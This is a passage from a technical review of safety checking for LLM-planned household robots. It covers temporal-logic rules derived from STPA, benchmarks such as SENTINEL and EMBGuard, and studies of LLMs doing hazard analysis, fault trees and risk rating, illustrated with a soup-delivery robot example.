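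The comparison with SELP and RoboGuard is less fair to those systems. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), SELP samples several temporal-logic translations of a command, takes a vote, and uses the result to restrict the plan. In RoboGuard, a trusted LLM turns general safety rules into formulas for the scene, and software changes any plan that conflicts with them. In its own tests, RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3% under attacks designed to make the planner produce them. The 39% in the table comes from a different test, which applied RoboGuard's rules to commands before there was a plan. Obi and colleagues themselves say that SELP assumes a safe command. The comparison shows that a rule-based plan checker filters commands poorly, but it doesn't measure how well the checker works on plans.

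Obi and colleagues wrote the first set of templates themselves, and SafeGate can authorise a command only if every hazard the LLM reports has a template. A rate of 92.8% on safe commands therefore means the library suited this benchmark well. In a home with unfamiliar objects, more hazards might lack a template, and the robot would stop more often. A test with commands from people who hadn't seen the library would show how much the result depends on it.

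In a further test with 30 simulated scenes, SafeGate blocked all 30 tasks, while RoboGuard authorised 28. Every task was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would also have scored perfectly. Ten of the scenes lacked information that the robot needed, and blocking all of them is hard to reconcile with SafeGate's low rate of questions in the larger benchmark. The contract, the plan check and the monitor had no numerical test. The researchers tried them on a real robot and report only that they worked and were useful.

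### Turning an unsafe control action into a formula

A program can check a plan against the results of STPA if someone translates each unsafe control action (UCA) into temporal logic. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) gives a translation rule for each type of UCA. In the formulas, c means that the context holds and a means that the controller gives the command. G means "always", X means "at the next step", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies".

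| Type of UCA | Formula that rules it out | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | G(c → ¬a) | Never give the command in this context |
| Too late | (c → a) ∧ G(¬c → X(c → a)) | Give the command as soon as the context begins |
| Too early | G((¬c ∧ X c) → ¬a) | Don't give the command just before the context begins |
| Applied too long | G((c ∧ a) → X(¬c → ¬a)) | Stop the command when the context ends |
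| Stopped too soon | G((c ∧ a) → X(¬a → ¬c)) | Continue the command until the context ends |

UCA-2 in the soup analysis is "the planner provides `HAND_OVER` while the soup is scalding". It belongs in the first row and becomes

G(soup_scalding → ¬HAND_OVER).

A program checks the original plan by working out whether the soup is scalding before each of the eight actions. The formula holds for the first seven steps because none of them is `HAND_OVER`. At step 8, the soup is scalding and the action is `HAND_OVER`, so the plan fails, and the program can report the step and the violated rule.

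A missing command is harder to translate, because "not provided" has two readings. If the context is "the stove is on" and the command is `SWITCH_OFF`, an earlier translation, G(c → a), would require the command at every moment when the stove is on, so the robot could never heat the soup. Petzold and von Hanxleden instead require the command at least once before the context ends, which allows the robot to heat the soup. It also allows the robot to deliver the soup before returning to switch off the stove, so an analyst who wants to rule this out must include leaving the kitchen in the context.

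The formula for "too early" can also miss hazards in plans. UCA-4 is switching on the stove before the pot is on it. If the robot switches on the stove, waits five minutes and then places the pot, the plan passes because the formula forbids `SWITCH_ON` only at the step that places the pot. The formula suits commands that continue over time, such as acceleration in the researchers' cruise control example. For a single command such as `SWITCH_ON`, the simpler rule G(SWITCH_ON → pot_on_stove) is better.

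A plan that does nothing could satisfy all these formulas. Petzold and von Hanxleden therefore add "desired control actions", which state when the controller should give a command to achieve its goal. For the soup robot, these would express H-4, the hazard that the grandmother gets no meal.

### SENTINEL: checking the rules, the plan and the movement

Temporal logic can also show at which stage a robot goes wrong. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model understands a safety rule, whether its plan follows the rule, and whether the simulated robot follows it while moving. Human experts labelled objects with properties such as "dangerous appliance" and "liquid", then wrote general rules about these properties. Software fills in the objects from each scene, so one rule about dangerous appliances applies to a stove in one kitchen and a microwave in another.

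To test understanding, the researchers gave models the rules in English and asked for formulas. A program checked whether each formula was logically equivalent to the experts' version. To test planning, they gave the models tasks in VirtualHome, included the rules in the prompt, and collected five plans for each task. For movement, they used AI2-THOR, a simulator with more detailed physics, and ran each of 211 scenes five times.

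| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans that reach the goal and follow the rules | Runs that reach the goal and follow the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 67.7% | 30.8% |

The tests behind the third and fourth columns used different simulators, tasks and rules, so the large drop between them doesn't measure how many safe plans become unsafe in motion. The order of the models also changes, with GPT-5 the weakest of these four at translation and planning but the best once the robot moved. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better at all three.

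Zhan and colleagues conclude that a model must understand the rules correctly to produce safe plans. The models that translated the rules well also planned well, though general ability could explain both. GPT-5's low translation score comes almost entirely from rules about forbidden states, of which it translated only 36.7% correctly, compared with 99.3% of the rules about order. In this test, a formula counts as wrong even if it forbids only slightly too much.

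Across the models, the hardest rules were conditional prohibitions, such as "if the stove is on, paper must not be near it". Most unsafe plans also broke rules of this kind. UCA-2 and many other UCAs have the same form, because each UCA joins a command to a context. This is a good reason to translate UCAs with fixed rules like those of Petzold and von Hanxleden instead of with an LLM.

Including the rules in the prompt helped the planner. DeepSeek's plans reached the goal safely 78.2% of the time without the rules, 84.1% with the rules in English and 88.8% with the formulas. For GPT-5, the corresponding figures were 62.3%, 66.0% and 67.7%. An analyst's list of constraints is therefore useful to the planner as well as to the checker, though neither model followed it every time.

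#### Safe plans that became unsafe

In one run, the robot picked up a wine bottle and then opened an overhead cabinet. The bottle collided with something as the robot reached up, although the order of the steps had seemed reasonable in the plan. Opening the cabinet first might not have solved the problem, because the open door could have blocked the way to the bottle. The plan included no information about the space the arm and bottle would need.

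Problems with carrying a lit candle were more persistent. The robot had to keep the candle at least half a metre from anything flammable. In 100 attempts at 20 candle tasks, GPT-5 never both completed the task and followed all the rules. In one example, the route-planning software took the robot past a towel because it had no information about fire. The researchers then added a safeguard that put out the candle whenever a flammable object came into view nearby. This fixed some runs but failed in most of the tasks, partly because the robot didn't see objects behind or beside it. Putting out the candle would also defeat the purpose of a task such as lighting a dark table.

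A fault in the low-level controller would have a similar effect on the soup robot. Even if the plan includes a cooling step and a check that the grandmother is awake, the robot can still take a corner too fast and spill the bowl.

### What a passed check proves

A plan check starts from a symbolic model, which contains the facts in the scene description and a rule for how each action changes them. Passing the check proves only that the plan follows the written safety rules in that model. The plan could still be unsafe in the kitchen if the safety rules, the facts or the modeled effects of the actions are wrong.

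Some of SENTINEL's published rules would let dangerous soup plans through. One requires only that a dangerous appliance be off eventually, so a robot could leave the stove on, deliver the soup and come back ten minutes later to turn it off. Another forbids drinking hot liquid but not giving it to someone else. The formula for UCA-2 would catch the second problem, because an analyst derived it from what the soup robot can do. Obi and colleagues criticise rule-based checkers for covering only what engineers thought of and being "structurally blind to everything else". The same criticism applies to SafeGate's own plan check, because its contract can contain only conditions from the templates.

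The facts can be wrong even if the rules are good. A formal checker that reads the same scene description as the planner shares any errors in that description, which is another common-cause failure. Facts can also be missing from the plan. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a paper towel near an oven. The plan shows whether the robot switches the oven off, but not how far away the towel is.

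The modeled effects of actions are the weakest point in the soup example. Suppose the planner adds a ten-minute `WAIT` after the step that turns off the stove. If the model's author wrote that soup is no longer scalding after ten minutes, the check passes, even though soup in a large covered pot may still be scalding. If the author wrote that waiting never cools anything, the check rejects every plan that relies on waiting, including safe ones. The designers could not determine the soup's actual temperature from either result.

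Such a formal check still has advantages over review by another LLM. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one LLM reviews the plan and another counts its safety violations. The count can change with the second LLM's version or the wording of its prompt, whereas a formal check gives the same answer each time and identifies the step at fault. Formal checking is also fast. SENTINEL's checker tested 100 recorded runs together in 0.82 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for testing each one separately.

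Checking takes more computation if the checker must consider everything the planner might do. The soup plan is a single sequence of eight steps, but a planner that could choose any of eight actions at each step would have 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible sequences. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify such systems, warns that exhaustive checking becomes impractical as plans get longer and the vocabulary grows. SENTINEL avoids this by joining the sampled runs into a tree and checking every branch. A pass therefore covers only the branches in the tree, and five runs per scene may easily miss a dangerous sequence that the planner could produce in another run.

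### Judging single actions from images

A hazard checker can rely less on a written scene description by judging each action from a picture. *HomeGuard* (2026) argues that symbolic rules struggle in cluttered homes because descriptions are unreliable, objects can interact in too many ways, and nobody can define every relevant fact by hand. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained two small vision-language models that each take an image and a proposed action and report whether the action is risky, which of seven kinds of risk it involves, and what causes the risk.

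The hazard depends on the action as well as the scene. In one example, a power strip lies beneath a potted plant. Watering the plant is risky, but moving the power strip away is safe, and so is watering the plant afterwards. The researchers varied scenes and actions in this way to make 15,100 training examples with computer-generated images. For the main test, they used 329 real photographs.

The larger of Choi and colleagues' two EMBGuard models judged correctly whether there was a risk in 54.3% of cases, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.1 and 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model. The researchers accurately describe this as competitive performance from a much smaller model. Four people who judged a balanced sample of the photographs were right 85.6% of the time, while the larger EMBGuard model scored 50.5% on the same sample. Random guessing would score about 50% if half the cases in the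 sample were risky.

False alarms are a large part of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 83.3% of the safe cases as risky. In a separate test with simulated household tasks, it detected 88.2% of the risky steps, but only 22.2% of its warnings were correct. A robot that obeyed these warnings would stop constantly, and its owner would probably turn them off. EMBGuard gave fewer false alarms but missed more of the risky steps.

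A warning also needs to identify the right danger. The researchers passed the guards' reports to other models, which chose a precaution. The choice matched the human solution 90.4% of the time when both the kind of risk and its cause were correct, 58.6% when only the cause was wrong, and 28.4% when both were wrong. For example, one guard reported a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a stove as a fire risk, which led to a precaution against the wrong accident. On the real photographs, when the larger EMBGuard model correctly recognised a risk, it identified the cause only 14.6% of the time.

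An image guard would have trouble with the soup robot for two further reasons. First, a photograph of a bowl doesn't reliably show its temperature, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a hazard outside the picture, such as a lit stove. Second, a guard that checks proposed actions can't check one the planner left out. If the plan omits `SWITCH_OFF`, the guard's last chance to intervene is to reject `GOTO(bedroom)`, and by then the camera may be pointing at the door.

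*RoboSafe* (2025) adds a memory to address such cases. Its software derives rules about the order of actions from the robot's recent actions and triggers replanning if the robot has broken one. It also uses camera images and stored experience to generate rules about the next action as program code. A record of `SWITCH_ON` could allow the software to flag the stove in the soup example even after the stove has left the camera's view, but only if the model that writes the rules generates one for this hazard.

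## Tests of language models as hazard analysts

Analysing every new plan by hand would take too long, so ARGOS and SafeGate use an LLM for much of this work. Most tests of LLMs as hazard analysts measure how many of the hazards the LLM lists are real. Few include a separate list of hazards that could show which ones the LLM missed.

### Early tests with ChatGPT

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on a water heater. They described the heater in short sentences and defined the dangerous event as water leaving the tank at more than 90 °C. For each command and each type of unsafe control action (UCA), they asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the controller could cause the dangerous event by switching on the heater too early. They also tested ChatGPT on two more complex versions of the heater,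 which had extra parts such as valves.

The two researchers, both experienced in STPA, judged the answers themselves. They labelled every word as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

| Version of the heater | Questions | Answers with something useful | Share of words that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 11% |
| Intermediate | 28 | 20 | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 36% |

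Overall, 64% of the answers contained something useful and 59% contained an error. The researchers' labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the researchers calculated kappa after discussing and revising their labels, so two analysts working separately would probably agree less.

Some correct answers had wrong reasons. ChatGPT correctly wrote that opening the inlet valve too early would not overheat the water, but its reason was that the valve has no effect on temperature, when the incoming water can cool the tank. An analyst who accepted this reason could overlook the danger of keeping the valve shut while the heater is on.

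The questions also left out the hardest part of the analysis, which is thinking of a context such as a sleeping person. Each one already gave ChatGPT the command, the type of UCA and the dangerous event.

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's analyses of automatic emergency braking in cars and electricity demand management with published analyses by human experts. When ChatGPT did the whole analysis from a single request, it found some new unsafe control actions (UCAs) but missed some of the experts'. When the researchers prompted it one step at a time, it found all of the experts' UCAs and added more. The best results came when human experts also examined each answer before asking the next question.

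Qi and colleagues conclude that people and ChatGPT together may outperform experts alone. Two independent teams of experts checked the results, but the paper's results don't include how often the teams agreed. The published analyses were also easy to match. For example, one of the UCAs for emergency braking is only that braking for too long or too short a time causes a hazard, without the context that the STPA handbook requires.

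The wording of the prompt also mattered. For 38 commands in the electricity system, a prompt that listed the parts of a UCA raised the share of correct UCAs by 9 percentage points over a plain request. But it produced an average of 1.5 fewer correct UCAs per command than a general prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. The general prompt is probably better, because a reviewer can delete a wrong UCA but may never notice a missing one.

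### Later tests of STPA and FMEA

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues report much higher scores for GPT-4o. They gave it the diagram of an aircraft braking system from the STPA handbook, with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA, using the same three labels as Diemert and Weber, rated 39 of the UCAs and 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful. The paper gives no measure of agreement between reviewers, and it acknowledges that the handbook may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

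The score for loss scenarios is too high. The list of hazards in the prompt included some from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these hazards. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which is unrelated to an aircraft's brakes. The reviewers rated all 22 useful, although the researchers had defined scenarios unrelated to the system as incorrect. If those 22 were counted as incorrect, 27 of the 50 scenarios (54%) would be useful.

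The LLM did better at a narrower task, deciding which losses each hazard could lead to. It found every link in five of the handbook's examples. It also suggested links that the handbook lacks, and the researchers agreed with several of them, such as the link between exposing a bystander to radiation and the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". A check like this might have caught some of the tracing errors in Negri's analysis of warehouse robots.

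LLMs working without an analyst's help seem to have more trouble connecting the steps. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) compared ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA and on the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive, but both LLMs failed to reason about the system as a whole. Neither built on its answers to earlier prompts, which is a serious weakness in STPA because each step builds on the one before. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, were more positive after guiding the same two chatbots through examples from healthcare and aviation.

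The study closest to robot planning is *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly through LLM-augmented STPA* (Jalali Alenjareghi, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026), which covers people and robots taking apart electric car batteries together. It used LLMs to identify unsafe control actions, trace failure modes and recommend precautions, and compared five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in several configurations. GPT-4.1 did best when the software gave it relevant information from a structured collection of safety standards. It scored 92 for hazard recall, normally the percentage of hazards in a reference list that a system finds, and 97 for compliance precision.

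Recall is more informative than the share of useful answers because it counts omissions, but only those of hazards on the reference list.

FMEA requires numerical ratings as well as a list of failures. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* compares a tool's tables for car systems with answers that experts had validated. The tool was 92% accurate at extracting signals from diagrams and sorting components into categories, but only 70–90% accurate at rating the severity, frequency and detectability of failures. It also couldn't reliably suggest new ways to detect a failure, which the soup robot's designers needed when they had no thermometer.

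### Fault trees

LLMs seem better at identifying how parts fail than how failures combine. In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) asked GPT-4 to draw fault trees for four systems from short descriptions, 15–20 times per system. They themselves judged the trees, with existing analyses for comparison, and argue that there is no objective measure of a good tree.

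In one system, an aircraft cabin's air supply depended on two air-conditioning packs both working. Either pack's failure would cause a loss of supply, which requires an OR gate, but GPT-4 used an AND gate, possibly because the description contained the word "both". If each pack failed independently on 1% of flights, the correct probability of losing supply would be about 2%, but GPT-4's tree would give 0.01%. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake with two gas sensors, using an OR gate for a failure that required both to fail. It also left the emergency brake out of an aircraft's braking system until the researchers prompted it.

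Clegg and colleagues usually needed 5–10 rounds of correction to get a usable draft. Most people in their research group still preferred this to drawing a tree from scratch. But users had to understand the system already to make the corrections, and nobody can already understand a new household robot plan that the LLM has just written.

Newer models also have difficulty using a fault tree that someone else has drawn. In Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *JFTA-Bench*, the LLM receives a complete tree and questions a simulated user to find every fault behind a breakdown. During the conversation, the user corrects an earlier statement, and the LLM has to return to that point. The benchmark has 126 trees with an average of 140 nodes. These are the results on a sample of 372 cases:

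| Model | One or two faults | Five or more faults | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 41.3% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 43.7% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 56.6% | 43.7% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 24.6% | 29.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best closed model, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best model with downloadable weights. For most models, the most common mistake was planning the conversation poorly, such as asking again about a part that the user had already described. Only 7–16% of the models' errors came from misreading the tree, so these scores are not evidence that they misunderstood AND and OR gates. The test doesn't measure whether an LLM can build a correct tree. LLMs drafted all but three of the trees, but experts checked them before the test.

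### Missing context in newer models' analyses

Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its 3,000 cases come from real hazard analyses in the car industry. All concern the same malfunction, in which the motor drives the car when it shouldn't, but the traffic, weather and speed vary. For each case, the LLM describes the hazardous event, the resulting harm and the people at risk. It then rates how often the situation occurs, how severe the harm would be and how easily people could avoid it. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

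The reference answers are better than those in the earlier studies. Certified safety engineers carried out the original analyses, and two engineers independently reviewed each case. The reviewers agreed on about 90% of the labels, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Another LLM, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the models' descriptions against these references. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores correlated strongly with those of certified engineers (Spearman correlations of 0.81–0.95).

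GPT-5.5 scored 0.98 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but only 0.20 for explaining how the traffic situation leads to the hazardous event. No model scored higher on the explanation. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible descriptions but rate the risk poorly. The score of 0.20 suggests that the descriptions are weak too, although a sensible explanation could lose points for differing from the reference.

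The researchers found that the models often left out critical details of the situation. In STPA, such an omission produces a UCA with an incomplete context. An LLM that made this mistake with the soup robot might write that handing over the bowl is dangerous without mentioning that the soup is scalding. No program could turn that into a useful rule, because the rule would forbid every delivery.

The models also rated risks poorly. The best one chose the correct safety level in 53% of cases. When asked to explain their reasoning first, the models wrongly decided that 41.0% of the cases with special safety requirements needed none, up from 14.9% without the explanation. SafeGate also relies on an LLM to judge how severe each hazard is, so developers should test whether extra reasoning makes those judgments more accurate or just more permissive.

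### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) treats an STPA tool as a system that can cause harm. Its controllers are the LLM, the software that checks its work and the engineer who uses it. Besides the hazards described earlier, the developers found that someone could alter the system description to steer the analysis. The tool could also attribute parts of one analysis to different versions of the LLM. When comparing the work of several LLMs, the software could also report complete disagreement even though the models had only used different names for the same things.

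The developers responded with 21 rules for the LLM's analysis and eight for the software around it, and tied each rule to a specific place in the code. A program creates a blank entry for every combination of a command and one of the four types of UCA. The LLM must fill each entry with a UCA or explain why none applies. Other checks flag vague constraints and safety standards that may not exist. If errors remain, the tool won't email the report unless the engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

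To measure the effect, the developers wrote 20 requests designed to elicit bad practice from the LLM, such as inventing a citation or skipping a type of UCA, and scored each answer from 0 to 2. With the 21 rules in the prompt, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect (1.05). Adding the eight software rules to the prompt made no measurable difference, which the developers expected because those rules work through the code.

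The test shows that specific instructions can make an LLM follow good practice, but not that the LLM finds more hazards, since an analysis that cites no fake standards can still overlook a sleeping person. The developers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, and no outside safety engineers scored the answers.

The blank entries don't guarantee a thorough analysis either. On three ordinary systems, with the same instructions, GPT-4o wrote an average of 45 UCAs per system and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 183. The LLM draws the control structure before the program creates the blanks, so if the LLM leaves a command out of the diagram, the program creates no blanks for it.

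The developers also report that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together rediscovered all eight software rules when analysing the tool's own design. The prompt already contained the rules, so this result is weak evidence that the models would have found them unaided.

### When the planner and the analyst share a model

Suppose the soup robot's planner wrongly predicts that five minutes of heating leaves soup lukewarm. If the same LLM then analyses the plan, it may write "not applicable" in the blank for a `WAIT` that lasts too long. The analysis would look complete but repeat the planner's mistake. This is a common-cause failure, like the one between the planner and its checker.

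The paired-model studies described alongside fault trees found that LLMs often fail on the same tasks or choose the same wrong answers. None of the tests above had an LLM analyse a robot plan it had written, but some results are relevant. When Clegg and colleagues had GPT-4 write several variations on the cabin air system, it analysed none of them correctly. Running the same model again would probably not have revealed the error.

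Switching to another vendor's model may not fix weak explanations of how a hazardous event arises. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and one of the Qwen models all scored between 0.18 and 0.20 for these explanations. Models from three developers therefore share the weakness, though their similar averages don't prove that they omitted the same details.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a judge favours models from its own family. They had Qwen3.6-Max and GPT-5.5 score the answers of two Qwen models, then compared both judges' scores with those of human experts. The two judges' correlations with the experts differed by at most 0.027, and the researchers conclude that family preference probably had little effect. However, a correlation stays the same if a judge adds half a point to every score, so the comparison can't rule out that Qwen3.6-Max is too lenient towards all Qwen models.

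The test of analysts on DESPITE tasks, suggested earlier, could measure the overlap more directly if the same LLM first planned each task and then listed the task's dangers. If the LLM missed 50% of the dangers it had triggered as a planner but only 5% of those it had avoided, its errors in the two roles would clearly overlap. Repeating the test with other LLMs as the analyst would show how much changing the model helps.

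#### Using different models

If designers use several LLMs as analysts, they should keep every hazard any of them finds until someone has reviewed it. A majority vote would discard hazards that only one model found, and finding those may be the main benefit of adding a second model.

The lists are hard to compare because they can describe the same hazard in different words. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* matches items by the words they share, and a method that compared their meaning found a match rate 43–61 percentage points higher. Without a good way to match items, engineers could mistake differences in wording for real disagreement, or review the same hazard several times.

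#### Using fixed rules

A conventional program can check plans and fault trees without relying on an LLM's judgment. It can check that every `SWITCH_ON` has a later `SWITCH_OFF`, or test a fault tree by trying each combination of failures. In the cabin air example, it would show that GPT-4's tree predicts no loss of supply when one pack fails. An engineer who knew that both packs had to work would see the mistake immediately. As with plan checks, though, the result depends on the rules and facts that the program receives.

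#### Using human review

A human reviewer can also miss what the LLM missed, especially after reading its analysis first. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an AI draft narrows an engineer's thinking. The engineer starts with the draft's categories, spends most of the time checking what the draft already contains, and doubts any hazard that the AI didn't mention. Managers may also allow less time for the analysis because the draft appeared quickly.

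Siddique argues that these effects multiply, causing a much greater loss than their sum. But if each effect removes a share of what remains, multiplying gives a smaller loss than adding. For example, three losses of 20% leave 0.8³ = 51% of the original quality, whereas adding them would leave 40%. The combined loss can exceed the sum only if the effects strengthen one another, as Siddique expects time pressure to do.

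The theory still needs testing on safety engineers. Siddique's figure that checking the draft takes 60–70% of an engineer's effort is an estimate. The closest experiment cited involved 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI for tasks beyond its abilities. But Diemert and Weber found that reading ChatGPT's reasons, even wrong ones, often gave them new ideas. They were examining short answers word by word, which is a more active task than approving a finished report.

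A sensible precaution is for engineers to write their own analysis before seeing the AI's, and then combine the two. Siddique also describes a version in which the AI receives the engineers' list and looks only for gaps. Separate lists also let engineers estimate missed hazards in the same way as with two independent teams of analysts, and the estimate has the same weakness.

No engineer can do this for every meal a household robot serves. Engineers could instead review the UCAs for the robot's skills before it goes on sale, using one or more LLMs to look for gaps. In the home, a program could check each plan against the reviewed constraints, and an LLM would only have to report anything in the scene that the review hadn't covered. This is a smaller task than a full hazard analysis, but the tests on car hazards suggest that even newer models may leave out the important detail.
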